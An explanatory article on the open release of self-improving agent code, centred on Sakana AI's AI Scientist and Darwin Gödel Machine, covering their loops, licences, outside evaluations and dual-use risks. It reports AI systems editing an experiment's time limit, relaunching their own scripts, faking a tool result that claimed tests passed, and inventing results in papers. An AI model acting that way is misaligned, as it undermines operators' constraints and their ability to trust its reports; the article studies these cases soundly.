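# Open release of self-improving agent code and its dual-use implications

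## How self-improving agents work and what a release contains

A self-improving agent is a program, built around a language model, that edits its own code, tests the edited version and keeps changes that score better. Researchers have been publishing such programs since 2024, along with related ones that carry out machine learning research, and many have put the code online for anyone to run. Machine learning researchers routinely release code so that others can check their results and build on them. Some people doubt that they should do so for programs whose purpose is to make AI systems more capable. Much of the disagreement depends on what the programs can do and which parts of them the developers release.

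In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" might follow once machines could design more capable machines. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself if it first proves that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Such proofs are out of reach for practical software, so today's agents make a change, run a test and check the score. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the history from these early ideas to current agents.

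### Base model and scaffold

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open files or run programs, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The code, prompts and tools that turn it into an agent are called the scaffold (some papers say "harness"), and the trained model that the scaffold calls is the base model. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the base model's weights, the numbers set by training, and Σ is the scaffold. They split the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, which is the code that decides which step comes next and when to stop.

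Updating θ requires training, which takes a lot of computing power and changes the model's behaviour broadly. Σ consists of text files, so changes to it are quick to make and easy to undo. They can still greatly affect what the agent accomplishes, because the scaffold determines what information the model receives and what it can act on. The self-improving agents discussed here edit Σ and leave θ unchanged. Their developers often couldn't change θ anyway, because they pay a company for each call to its model.

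### One turn of the loop

Suppose a hypothetical coding agent is tested on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The system keeps an archive of agent versions, three so far, and picks one at random to modify next. Each version's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of offspring, so the draw favors versions with high scores and few offspring.

| Version | Tasks solved | Offspring | Weight | Chance of selection |
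|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 50 | 4 | 0.40 / 5 = 0.08 | 16% |
| B | 18 of 50 | 1 | 0.36 / 2 = 0.18 | 36% |
| C | 12 of 50 | 0 | 0.24 / 1 = 0.24 | 48% |

C is the weakest coder but the most likely to be picked, because no earlier turn has built on it. Suppose the system draws B instead. It gives B the logs of B's 32 failures, and B concludes that in 11 of them it submitted a fix without running the project's own tests. B writes itself an instruction to add a step that runs those tests and returns any error to the base model before submission. It then makes the change in a copy of its own code, adding about 40 lines, and this copy becomes version D.

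The system first tests D on ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. It discards any version that has broken its own editing tools, since such a version can neither solve tasks nor modify itself. D passes and attempts the full 50. It solves 8 of the 11 tasks that B had failed because of the missing tests, but fails 2 that B had solved, for a score of 24. The system stores D with its score and adds one to B's offspring count. D has a slightly better than even chance of being picked in the next draw. The whole process runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what running code can reach, because the loop executes code that no person has read.

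The steps follow the design of the self-rewriting coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). That system would have stored D even if D had scored worse than B, because a weak version may contain an idea that proves useful several generations later. Simpler loops keep only the current best version.

D's extra six tasks could be luck. Base models give different answers on different runs, and ten tasks changed their outcome between B and D. If the edit did nothing and each of those ten was equally likely to go either way, D would still come out ahead on eight or more of them about one time in eighteen. That is tolerable for a single edit, but eighty useless edits would produce about four results that good, and the loop is built to favour them. The score that guides the search therefore tends to overstate the ability of the agents it selects, and a fair measurement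 needs tasks that were never used in the search. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. It found that 60% reported results on such unused tasks, and that only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice more and measured the results.

Many of the scores come from two public benchmarks. SWE-bench contains 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent solves an issue by changing the project's code so that tests that used to fail now pass. Polyglot, described in *Aider Polyglot* by the research institute Epoch AI, contains 225 hard programming exercises in six languages. The agent normally gets a second attempt after seeing the test errors.

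SWE-bench scores in this field usually refer to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers checked by hand. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the subset, stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Its reviewers looked at 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model they probed could also reproduce some original fixes or task details from memory. Comparing two scaffolds on the same base model is still fairly reliable, since both have access to the same memorised answers, but the absolute percentages are much less informative.

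### What the system improves

The coding agent above differs from agents that automate research, such as The AI Scientist (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The AI Scientist designs machine learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results, but it does not change its own scaffold. Its findings might help someone build a better AI system later, whereas an agent that rewrites its scaffold benefits immediately, in its next version.

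A system that trains its successor would go further and change θ by choosing the data, designing the training run and producing a new base model. Zhang and colleagues left this to future work because training a base model takes far more computing power than editing a scaffold. The large AI companies are the closest to building such a system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites an essay in which Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on.

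Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at making further improvements. Repetition alone does not qualify. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a coding agent. If the agent adopts a standing instruction to run tests before submitting, it works better but finds improvements the same way as before. Suppose instead that it has a procedure for revising the rules it uses to select training examples. If it replaces that procedure with one that tries out several candidate rules, and uses the new procedure in later rounds, the change is recursive by the paper's definition.

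Version D falls between these cases. It will write the next edit to its own scaffold, which is a coding task. Because D codes better than B did, it may also be better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues rely on this assumption and call it key. A swap test would check it directly by having B and D each start from version A with the same budget, then comparing the agents they produce. The audit by Chen, Zhu and Zheng included 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison and 4 ran one of this kind.

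The 2026 surveys largely agree on the state of the field. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. *AI4AI Survey* (2026) adds that people still mostly set the goals and decide what counts as progress.

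### Parts and forms of a release

"Releasing the system" can mean several things, because its makers can publish some parts and hold back others.

| Part | What it contains | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The method and the results | Rebuild the system, with effort and some guesswork |
| Prompts | The standing instructions to the base model | Reproduce behaviour that depends on exact wording |
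| Scaffold code | The starting agent and the loop that modifies it | Run the search on any task that has a score |
| Evolved agents | The versions that the search produced | Use the gains without paying for the search |
| Run logs | Each edit, its score and the model's output | Study how the agent changed, including where it went wrong |
| Model weights | The base model's trained parameters | Run and retrain the model without its maker's consent |

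Publishing the loop has a different effect from publishing the best agent it produces, because the search is the expensive part. Someone who downloads the loop still has to pay for many model calls before getting anything out of it, while an evolved agent can be used immediately. A team that rents its base model has no weights to release, and anyone who runs the team's code also has to rent a model, from a company that can refuse the customer or watch for misuse. That check disappears if the scaffold also works with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters people can download and run outside the maker's control.

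The makers also choose licence terms for each part. An open-source licence, in the strict sense, lets anyone use, change and share the code for any purpose, so the author gives up the right to object to a use. Anyone can read source-available code, but its licence restricts some uses, such as commercial ones. A use-restricted licence forbids named harmful applications, such as weapons development or covert surveillance. A restriction gives the owner grounds for a complaint against users the owner can identify, but it doesn't physically stop anyone, so it deters companies much more than anonymous criminals.

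Access on request works earlier, since the holder decides who receives a copy and can ask what it is for, although a recipient may pass the copy on. The most closed form of publication is a paper without code, and how much it withholds depends on how much the method relies on details the paper leaves out. An author can later release code that was closed, but cannot recall copies that others have already made.

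### The case for release and the case against

Three concepts recur throughout the argument. A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a coding agent that maintains software well can also write malicious software well. Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from those who first had it to many others, through papers, job changes and independent rediscovery as well as released code. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose attackers succeed in 30 of 100 attempts with tools already in circulation, and in 33 with a newly released agent. The marginal risk is the 3 additional successes. In practice nobody has figures this clean, and much of the disagreement is about what to count as already possible without the release.

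Supporters of release argue that claims about self-improvement are unusually easy to get wrong, and that outsiders can check them only if they can rerun the loop and read its logs. They also argue that safety researchers outside the big companies need working systems to study, preferably while the systems are still weak enough to fail harmlessly. Supporters expect the benefits to spread, too. Lu and colleagues put the cost of a machine-written paper at under $15 and saw this as a chance to democratize research. Supporters add that most of an agent's ability comes from the base model, and releasing a scaffold doesn't make that model more available. They expect the largest companies to build self-improving systems whatever academics do, so they think withholding academic code mainly limits the technique to a few companies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that stronger coding agents could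 be dual-use but judged that the research benefits outweighed the risks.

Opponents point out that a release is permanent, even though the conditions around it can change. Zhang and colleagues found that their evolved agent's gains carried over to base models the search had never used, so a scaffold that is harmless with this year's model may be less so with next year's. A user can also delete the sandbox and the warnings, or replace the benchmark with a score for breaking into computers, and the loop will then search for whatever raises that score. Opponents also distrust assessing the marginal risk of one release at a time, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody assessed. They add that if self-improvement does begin to compound, the early releases will have mattered most, and developers will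 have chosen to make them when they knew least about the consequences.

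## The AI Scientist: how its code was released and what outsiders found

The release of The AI Scientist shows unusually well what outsiders can do with published agent code, although the system does not rewrite its own scaffold. The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI built the system with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. In August 2024 they put the code, prompts, generated papers and experimental results online together, and several people then examined them.

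### From idea to reviewed manuscript

A user first gives the program a template, which contains a small working experiment (such as a script that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare), plotting code and a blank conference paper. The base model proposes research ideas that build on the template and scores each for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that look too close to existing work.

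Next, in the experimental stage, a coding assistant called Aider edits the experiment script, runs it, takes notes on the results and plans the next run, for up to five runs. If a run crashes or exceeds its time limit, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. After the experiments, Aider fills in the blank paper section by section, under instructions to use only real results and real citations.

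In the last stage, a base model reviews the text of the finished paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gives it a score, where 6 means "weak accept". Lu and colleagues compared this automated reviewer with the decisions on 500 papers submitted in 2022 to ICLR, another leading conference. When accepted and rejected papers counted equally, the reviewer was right 65% of the time, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment. But it was more lenient than people, accepting 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers.

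The team ran four base models on three templates, with about 50 ideas for each pairing. Each model's total results across the templates were as follows.

| Base model | Ideas | Judged novel by the system | Finished papers | Mean score, by template | Cost per finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 3.4 to 4.1 | about $9 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 45 | 2.9 to 3.7 | about $20 |
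| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 90 | 3.1 to 3.3 | about $0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 2.0 to 2.3 | about $5 |

The best papers scored a 6, but the average scores fall well short of acceptance. The DeepSeek row matters most for misuse because DeepSeek Coder is an open-weight model, which no company can control once it has been downloaded. It also finished more papers than any other model, at roughly 33 cents each.

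### What the team released, and on what terms

The release, which SiliconANGLE (2024) covered on 13 August, included more than is usual in the field. Besides the code, the team posted the runs and data behind its paper, including the many runs that produced nothing good.

Lu and colleagues wrote that they shared the work "primarily to show what is currently possible" and to hint at what soon would be. They advised readers to treat the generated papers as hints to follow up and not to take their scientific content at face value. Sakana AI was more ambitious in its announcement of the system. It wanted the system to work with any company's base model, and it planned to use the process later to produce "self-improving AI research" in a closed loop with open models.

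In the README, the introductory page of the code repository, Lu and colleagues warn users that the program will execute code written by a language model, which might install dangerous packages, access the web or start new processes. They ask users to run it in a container, a common form of sandbox, and to restrict its web access. In the paper they also recommended limits on storage, but they acknowledged that the code itself had "minimal direct sandboxing", which left users responsible for containing the program. The README does offer a container file, but a volunteer contributed it and it sits in a folder for experimental material.

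Sources disagree about the licence. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), the project's paper in *Nature*, lists both versions of the system under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. *Sakana AI Scientist (v1)*, a catalogue entry on the first version scored in May 2026, lists a non-standard licence and advises readers to check its terms before reusing the code. In *AI Scientist-v2*, a review of the second version, the software developer Hoang Yell identifies its terms as a custom "AI Scientist Source Code License". Yell writes that it legally requires anyone who publishes something the system generated to disclose that an AI wrote it.

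An old copy of the first version's README, which another GitHub user still hosts, mentions a model version from October 2024 and contains no disclosure rule. The first version therefore probably moved to the custom licence between October 2024 and May 2026. The *Nature* paper, which the journal accepted in February 2026, may describe the earlier terms.

At launch, the company had already argued that people must label papers and reviews that are substantially machine-written, and the custom licence later made such disclosure a condition of use. But the earlier Apache licence is irrevocable, so anyone who copied the code under it can keep using that copy without disclosing anything, whether or not a court would enforce the new clause. GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies of the repository by February 2025.

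### The self-relaunching script and the edited time limit

In the 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues described several runs in which the system wrote code they had not expected. In one run, it added a command to the experiment script that launched the script again. Each copy started another, and the number of running processes grew until someone had to intervene. In a different run, it changed the script to save a checkpoint, a stored copy of the model in training, after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. Sometimes, when an experiment ran past its time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It also occasionally imported Python libraries that the researchers did not recognize.

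Sakana AI presented the relaunch and the time-limit edit as "bloopers", in which the system had modified its own execution script to improve its chance of success. The paper treated them more seriously, noting that bypassing an experimenter's constraints could have implications for AI safety. It also reported that the loose set-up had some benefits. For example, the researchers had forgotten to create an output folder in one template, and every run that produced a paper had found and fixed the error.

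The time-limit edit resembled behavior that safety researchers had long predicted. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and remove restrictions, because both usually help it reach the goal. The edit would have been a small real example of this if the AI Scientist had gone around a limit that its operators imposed.

One commenter in an online discussion checked the released files. The experiment is in experiment.py, which starts as a template written by people and which the system is meant to edit. A separate file, perform_experiments.py, runs the experiment and stops it after 7,200 seconds. Tampering with that second file would have been a clear case of removing an operator's restriction.

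The code in the company's published screenshot didn't look like the outer file. It compared the current time with a variable called og_t0, which the released experiment templates also use to time their runs. The commenter concluded that the system had probably changed a limit inside the experiment script, in an earlier version of the code that handled timeouts differently. If so, it edited the file it was supposed to edit, and its instructions didn't forbid changing the time limit.

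The relaunch also had a mundane explanation. According to the prompt, "we" would run a certain command after each change, and the base model's change had to use that command format. A model could easily misread this as a request to make the script issue the command itself. Saving a terabyte of checkpoints wasted space and did nothing to advance the experiment, so it is a poor example of a system gathering resources for a purpose.

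The commenter could not settle the matter completely because the screenshots matched nothing in the released logs, leaving it unclear which version of the code had produced them. The commenter asked the developers for clarification on GitHub. Another participant accepted that the system had probably misunderstood its task but was still concerned that it had removed a limit. That is a fair point about sandboxing, and the runaway processes were a nuisance whatever caused them. But the incidents are weak evidence that the system was seeking resources or resisting control.

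Without the code, outsiders would have had only the company's description and a screenshot. The more dramatic version of the story has survived even though the code is available. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) tells it under a heading about breaking out of constraints and says the experiments ran in a "controlled sandbox environment" with fixed time limits, which is hard to reconcile with the original admission of minimal sandboxing.

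### Running the code from outside

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the most detailed outside test, reported in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They observed that the system's most enthusiastic reviewers had not run it and were relying on Sakana's own information. They needed the code because they wanted to see what the system would do on a topic its developers had not chosen.

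Baumgart, a third-year undergraduate with basic knowledge of machine learning, did the practical work. Installation took about five hours. Writing a template took another fifteen, which surprised the team because they had assumed a prompt would be enough. The template trained a simple recommender system, which predicts how users will rate films, on a public set of 100,000 ratings. The research goal was to reduce the recommender's energy use. The team supplied two seed ideas, and The AI Scientist, using GPT-4o as its base model, added ten more.

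The system labelled all twelve ideas as novel, but several were well known, including micro-batching, a standard way of processing training examples in small groups. Both seed ideas were also already in the literature. The evaluators blamed the keyword search, which looks for similar wording and does little to compare the substance of ideas.

Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. The other seven led to manuscripts with a median of five references. Only 5 of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here".

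In the more serious errors, manuscripts claimed successes that their experiments did not support. One experiment concerned cross-validation, a way of testing a model by splitting the data into parts and leaving out each part in turn. It aimed to save energy by choosing the number of parts adaptively, and the system planned to compare settings of two, three, four and five. Its code left the setting at two throughout, and it never reran the ordinary method for comparison. The manuscript still presented the new method as superior, although according to the evaluators it can only save energy, not improve performance. Another manuscript claimed to have saved energy because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up.

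The built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but it missed their most serious faults. The team also gave it ten human-written papers, half of which a conference had accepted. The reviewer rejected nine, including at least four of the accepted ones. Ten papers are too few to overturn the developers' test on 500, but a reviewer that rejects nearly everything can seem accurate when it is given bad papers.

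The developers had already reported a similar crash rate. In their own results for GPT-4o, 51% of the ideas that the system judged novel (69 of 136) got through the experimental stage, compared with 58% (7 of 12) in the test by Beel and colleagues. The developers had also admitted to invented results and faulty implementations. The outside test added a sense of how often these problems occur when a stranger uses the system, and good evidence that its novelty label means very little. The developers had relied on that label when they reported 146 of 154 ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as novel.

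The evaluators were nevertheless impressed. The seven manuscripts cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, and each took about three and a half hours of human work. The evaluators compared the manuscripts to those of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, and estimated that such a student would need 20 to 40 hours for the same work.

A student project at the same university repeated the test with the same film ratings. In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan (2025) ran eight experiments. Three failed, and the other five produced papers that cost around €9 each. Papoyan informally judged that all five ideas were already known, though the system had marked four of them as novel. The agreement between the two tests gives more confidence in the findings about the software, but it adds little about other research areas because Papoyan used the same topic, data and base model.

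Both tests used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how the same code would perform with a current model. Users can switch to a new base model by editing one file. For the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues ran the system with models released over roughly two years and found that newer ones produced papers with higher scores. Those scores came from their own automated reviewer and should be treated with caution, but the trend is unsurprising. Released code of this kind produces better results as base models improve, even if no one develops the scaffold further. The quality problems that made the 2024 system look harmless should therefore carry little weight in a decision about releasing a similar scaffold today.

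### Looking for copied ideas

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science examined whether machine-generated research was original. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate its novelty. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source.

The experts examined 50 documents. Ten were papers the AI Scientist's developers had chosen to showcase. The other 40 were research proposals from a different system, 36 of which Gupta and Pruthi generated for the study with that system's public code. The experts scored each document from 1, completely original, to 5, a direct copy in which each part of the method corresponds to a part of one or two earlier papers. A 4 meant that a significant portion of the method was a mix of two or three earlier works. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the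 suspected source's authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

Twelve of the 50 documents, or 24%, kept a 4 or 5 after this check. Including cases in which the original authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. Two of the ten AI Scientist papers received a 5 and one received a 4, and the original authors confirmed all three. None of the documents credited the original work.

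The study needed only the published PDFs of those ten papers, so a company that had kept its code secret but publicized its best results would have been just as exposed. The code did help explain how the copies got through, because the AI Scientist uses a common type of novelty check that searches Semantic Scholar and asks a base model to compare the results. Gupta and Pruthi tested this type of check on deliberately plagiarized proposals, and it caught 51% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% with GPT-4o. Both models caught about 89% when given the source paper directly, so the main weakness is finding the right paper to compare. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals they tried on it.

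The study included no human-written papers, which is a serious gap. Machine learning researchers routinely borrow from each other, and experts told to find plagiarism might have given some ordinary workshop papers a 4 as well. The design also encourages overzealous scoring, and in four cases the original authors lowered a score by two points or more. The confirmed 5s are harder to dismiss because the method had a direct counterpart in earlier work in two of ten papers that the developers had picked to show what the system could do.

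### The workshop experiment

In April 2025 the company released a second version of the system. Version 1 extends an experiment that a person has written, whereas version 2 can write its own starting code. It then explores many variants in a tree search. It runs each variant, marks it as working or broken, and builds further variants on the most promising ones. Because the code was published, outsiders could again quickly check the publicity. The blogger lovkush, in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, pointed out that the stage that generates ideas still takes human-written code as input. The claim that version 2 had eliminated its reliance on human-written templates was therefore false, taken literally. The same post granted that this code was generic and that the new version was more open-ended.

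By then the team had submitted three manuscripts written by version 2 to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in all. Its human reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be one of them.

One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two fell short of the threshold. The team withdrew all three as planned, because it did not want to set a precedent before the field had rules for such papers.

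The result was a first, but the workshop was much easier to get into than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. If each of the three manuscripts had been a typical submission, about two would have been accepted, with roughly a one-in-five chance of one or none. The result is therefore consistent with the system's papers being about average for that workshop or somewhat below. The team's researchers also reviewed the three papers and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

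People also chose which papers to send. The team filtered the system's output at each stage, keeping ideas that suited the workshop and checking that the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues argue that this only saved money, since without the filter the system would have produced the same three papers along with others. The three papers would have been the same, but people in the workshop experiment were doing a check that the first version of the system could not do. Beel and colleagues had found that it could not tell when its own code failed to test its own idea. The experiment therefore shows that the system could write an acceptable workshop paper with nobody editing the text, but not that it could have recognized which of its papers was acceptable.

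The team had ethics approval for the test from the University of British Columbia, and permission from the conference leadership and the workshop's organizers. These safeguards don't apply to someone who downloads the code and submits the results under their own name, and the custom licence requires only that they disclose the use of AI.

### Mass-produced papers

The developers themselves warned in 2024 that automatic submission could overwhelm peer review, and that reviewers who relied on the automated reviewer could lower review quality. The *Nature* paper adds that people could inflate their credentials or use others' ideas without credit. In a conference talk on *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, who co-led the project, called for community norms to deal with a potential influx of machine-written papers. The developers also raised more remote dangers, such as malware, or toxic substances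 if someone connected the system to a robotic biology laboratory.

The AI Scientist could burden peer review because its papers cost so little to produce. At the 2024 DeepSeek price, a thousand finished papers would cost about $330. Nearly all would deserve rejection, but reviewers would have to spend time finding that out, so the poor quality that Beel and colleagues documented does little to reduce the concern. They thought that a superficial reviewer might not recognize the manuscripts as machine-written, and that a student could pass a course with one if the instructor did not look closely at the code.

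It is much less clear whether the released code has contributed to such a flood. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Autonomous AI Scientist Raises Scientific Integrity Concerns* (2024), relays expert warnings about journals filling up with low-quality or fabricated studies, but the news coverage behind it described no harm that had already happened. The evaluations by Beel, Papoyan, and Gupta and Pruthi measured the system's output and did not trace any submissions to its users. The copies and stars on GitHub are evidence of interest, and the README lists templates that volunteers contributed for subjects such as infectious disease modelling and earthquake prediction, but none of this shows how many users submitted a paper anywhere.

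Such evidence would be difficult to collect. A finished manuscript is an ordinary PDF, and a dishonest author has good reason not to mention the tool. The disclosure clause makes honest users easier to count, but they were not the main concern. Editors who noticed a rise in machine-written submissions would also struggle to tell which came from this program and which from general chatbots, which anyone can ask to write a paper.

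The chatbots are also the main reason to think the marginal risk was small. In early 2025 Beel and colleagues judged that tools like the AI Scientist had little practical value for researchers, whereas ChatGPT and coding assistants were already useful. Someone who wanted to pad a publication list could use those and make up the results. The AI Scientist made it easier to produce papers in volume, since it runs real experiments and can write dozens of papers without anyone typing a prompt for each one. But the 2024 paper described the method in detail and printed the prompts, so a competent programmer could have rebuilt much of the system without the released code.

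The gain in verification is easier to document. Because the code was public, an undergraduate could test the company's claims on a new topic for $42 in model fees, a blogger could correct a claim about templates, and an anonymous commenter could debunk an alarming story about an AI removing its own limits. A more restrictive release would have preserved some of this outside checking. Beel's group could presumably have obtained the code on request because they were academics with an obvious research purpose, and Gupta and Pruthi needed only the papers. An application process would have been most likely to deter the commenter and the blogger, since neither had a project to describe when they started reading.

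On the evidence so far, the decision to publish the first version seems reasonable, but the team was a little careless in carrying it out. The team's warnings were honest, but it could have released the code with a working sandbox on by default and attached the disclosure rule from the first day, before more than a thousand people had copied the code without that rule. Neither step would have hindered anyone who wanted to check the results.

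## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: code released with a safety warning

In May 2025, nine months after the AI Scientist's release, Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia published the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, and again put the code online. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) builds a more efficient search on the DGM's code, and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the DGM by making more of the system editable. All three repositories carry almost the same warning, which leaves users responsible for whatever the code does on their machines.

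### How the system picks, edits and tests agents

The DGM starts from one simple coding agent with two tools: a shell for running commands and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. Each round begins with a random draw of parents from the archive, two at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight, w = s × h, where

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n).

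Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. The formula for s magnifies differences in α. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks has an s of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has an s of about 0.05, so the program is roughly ten times as likely to pick the first if neither has offspring. If the first has nine offspring that can still edit code and the second has none, the program is about equally likely to pick either.

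A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then proposes a change to the parent's code. It receives that code, the log of a task the parent failed, the attempted fix, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. The proposal must be a single improvement that would help on any project, written like a GitHub feature request. The parent handles this request as an ordinary coding task, except that the code it has to change is its own.

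The resulting child attempts ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, fifty more. On SWE-bench, if a child solves over 40% of these and is one of the two best so far, it attempts another 140. In the SWE-bench run, 51% of children could still edit code, which is the only condition for joining the archive.

The diagnosing model sees the hidden tests, so its request could lead an agent to cheat by storing answers in its own code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. The agents also improved on tasks that were not used in the search, which stored answers would not explain.

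### Results, controls and cost

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. A separate run raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the later SWE-bench agents descended from an agent with one useful edit. The edit replaced the editor's overwrite command with a command that replaces a given piece of text only if it occurs exactly once in the file. Later edits had the agent write several solutions and have a model choose the best, or review its earlier attempts before trying again. Human engineers had already built similar features into other coding agents, but nobody told this system to add them.

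The team also ran three reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a small subset of the benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
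| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive clearly helps, since the search got almost nowhere without it. The evidence that self-improvement helps is weaker. When the unimproved starting agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Only the 11-point difference suggests that better coding agents also make better edits to themselves. The full run also cost more, about $22,000 compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs of the full system only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system's advantage on SWE-bench is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

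A SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Anyone who downloads the finished agent can skip that run, so it matters whether the agent still works well with a different base model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had never used, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. The agent evolved on Polyglot barely helped other models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3%. The team counts these results as further evidence that the gains generalize, but each increase amounts to about three extra tasks out of 225. An evolved agent may therefore help its next user a lot or hardly at all, and the score from the original search isn't enough to tell how much.

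### The repository and its warning

Zhang and colleagues published the starting agent, the search loop, the prompts and the code for running both benchmarks. They also linked to a folder with all the model output from the paper's experiments. The paper includes the edits that led to the best agent on each benchmark, so a patient reader can rebuild those agents without running the $22,000 search. To start a new search, a user installs the software, supplies account keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, and enters one command.

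The team had promised in the paper's ethics statement to leave out any component that grants elevated system access, and to include sandboxing by default, guardrails and clear documentation of the intended use. The set-up requires Docker, which runs programs in containers. That is an improvement on the AI Scientist, whose users had to arrange a container themselves. But the README has only four sentences about safety. In them, the team warns that the program runs untrusted code written by a model. The team considers overtly malicious actions highly unlikely "with the models we use", but says the code may still behave destructively, and that anyone using the repository must "acknowledge and accept these risks."

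The team's own precautions went further. It ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits and limited network access, monitored the scores and code changes, and kept a record of each edit. It also never used the evolved agents for real software development. The released code includes some of these safeguards, such as the containers and the record of edits, but users have to supervise runs themselves. The README has no guidance on what to watch for, when to stop a run, or how much it is likely to cost. If Docker reports a permission error, the README tells users to add their account to Docker's user group, which is a routine step but effectively gives the account administrator-level control of the machine.

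A warning like this has weaknesses as a safety measure. Users who accept the risk to their own computers can't accept it for other people whose systems a runaway agent might damage. The team's reassurance also applies only to its own settings and models, and anyone with the code can change both. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues write that they are confident their work was never unsafe but that scaled-up versions could be, and the release gives others the means to build such versions.

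In the team's defence, researchers normally publish software without any guarantee, and most people who can run this program will understand the warning. A malicious user could delete stronger protections, but they would help with honest mistakes, which were the more likely problem with the models of 2025. The team could easily have added a spending limit, a network block and a check that stops the program from running outside a container, and a careless user would have had to switch them off on purpose.

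### The faked tests and the missing markers

The team disclosed two kinds of misbehaviour in its own system. One came from the base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool when its context grew very long. In one log it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although no test had run. According to Sakana AI's announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the invented log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

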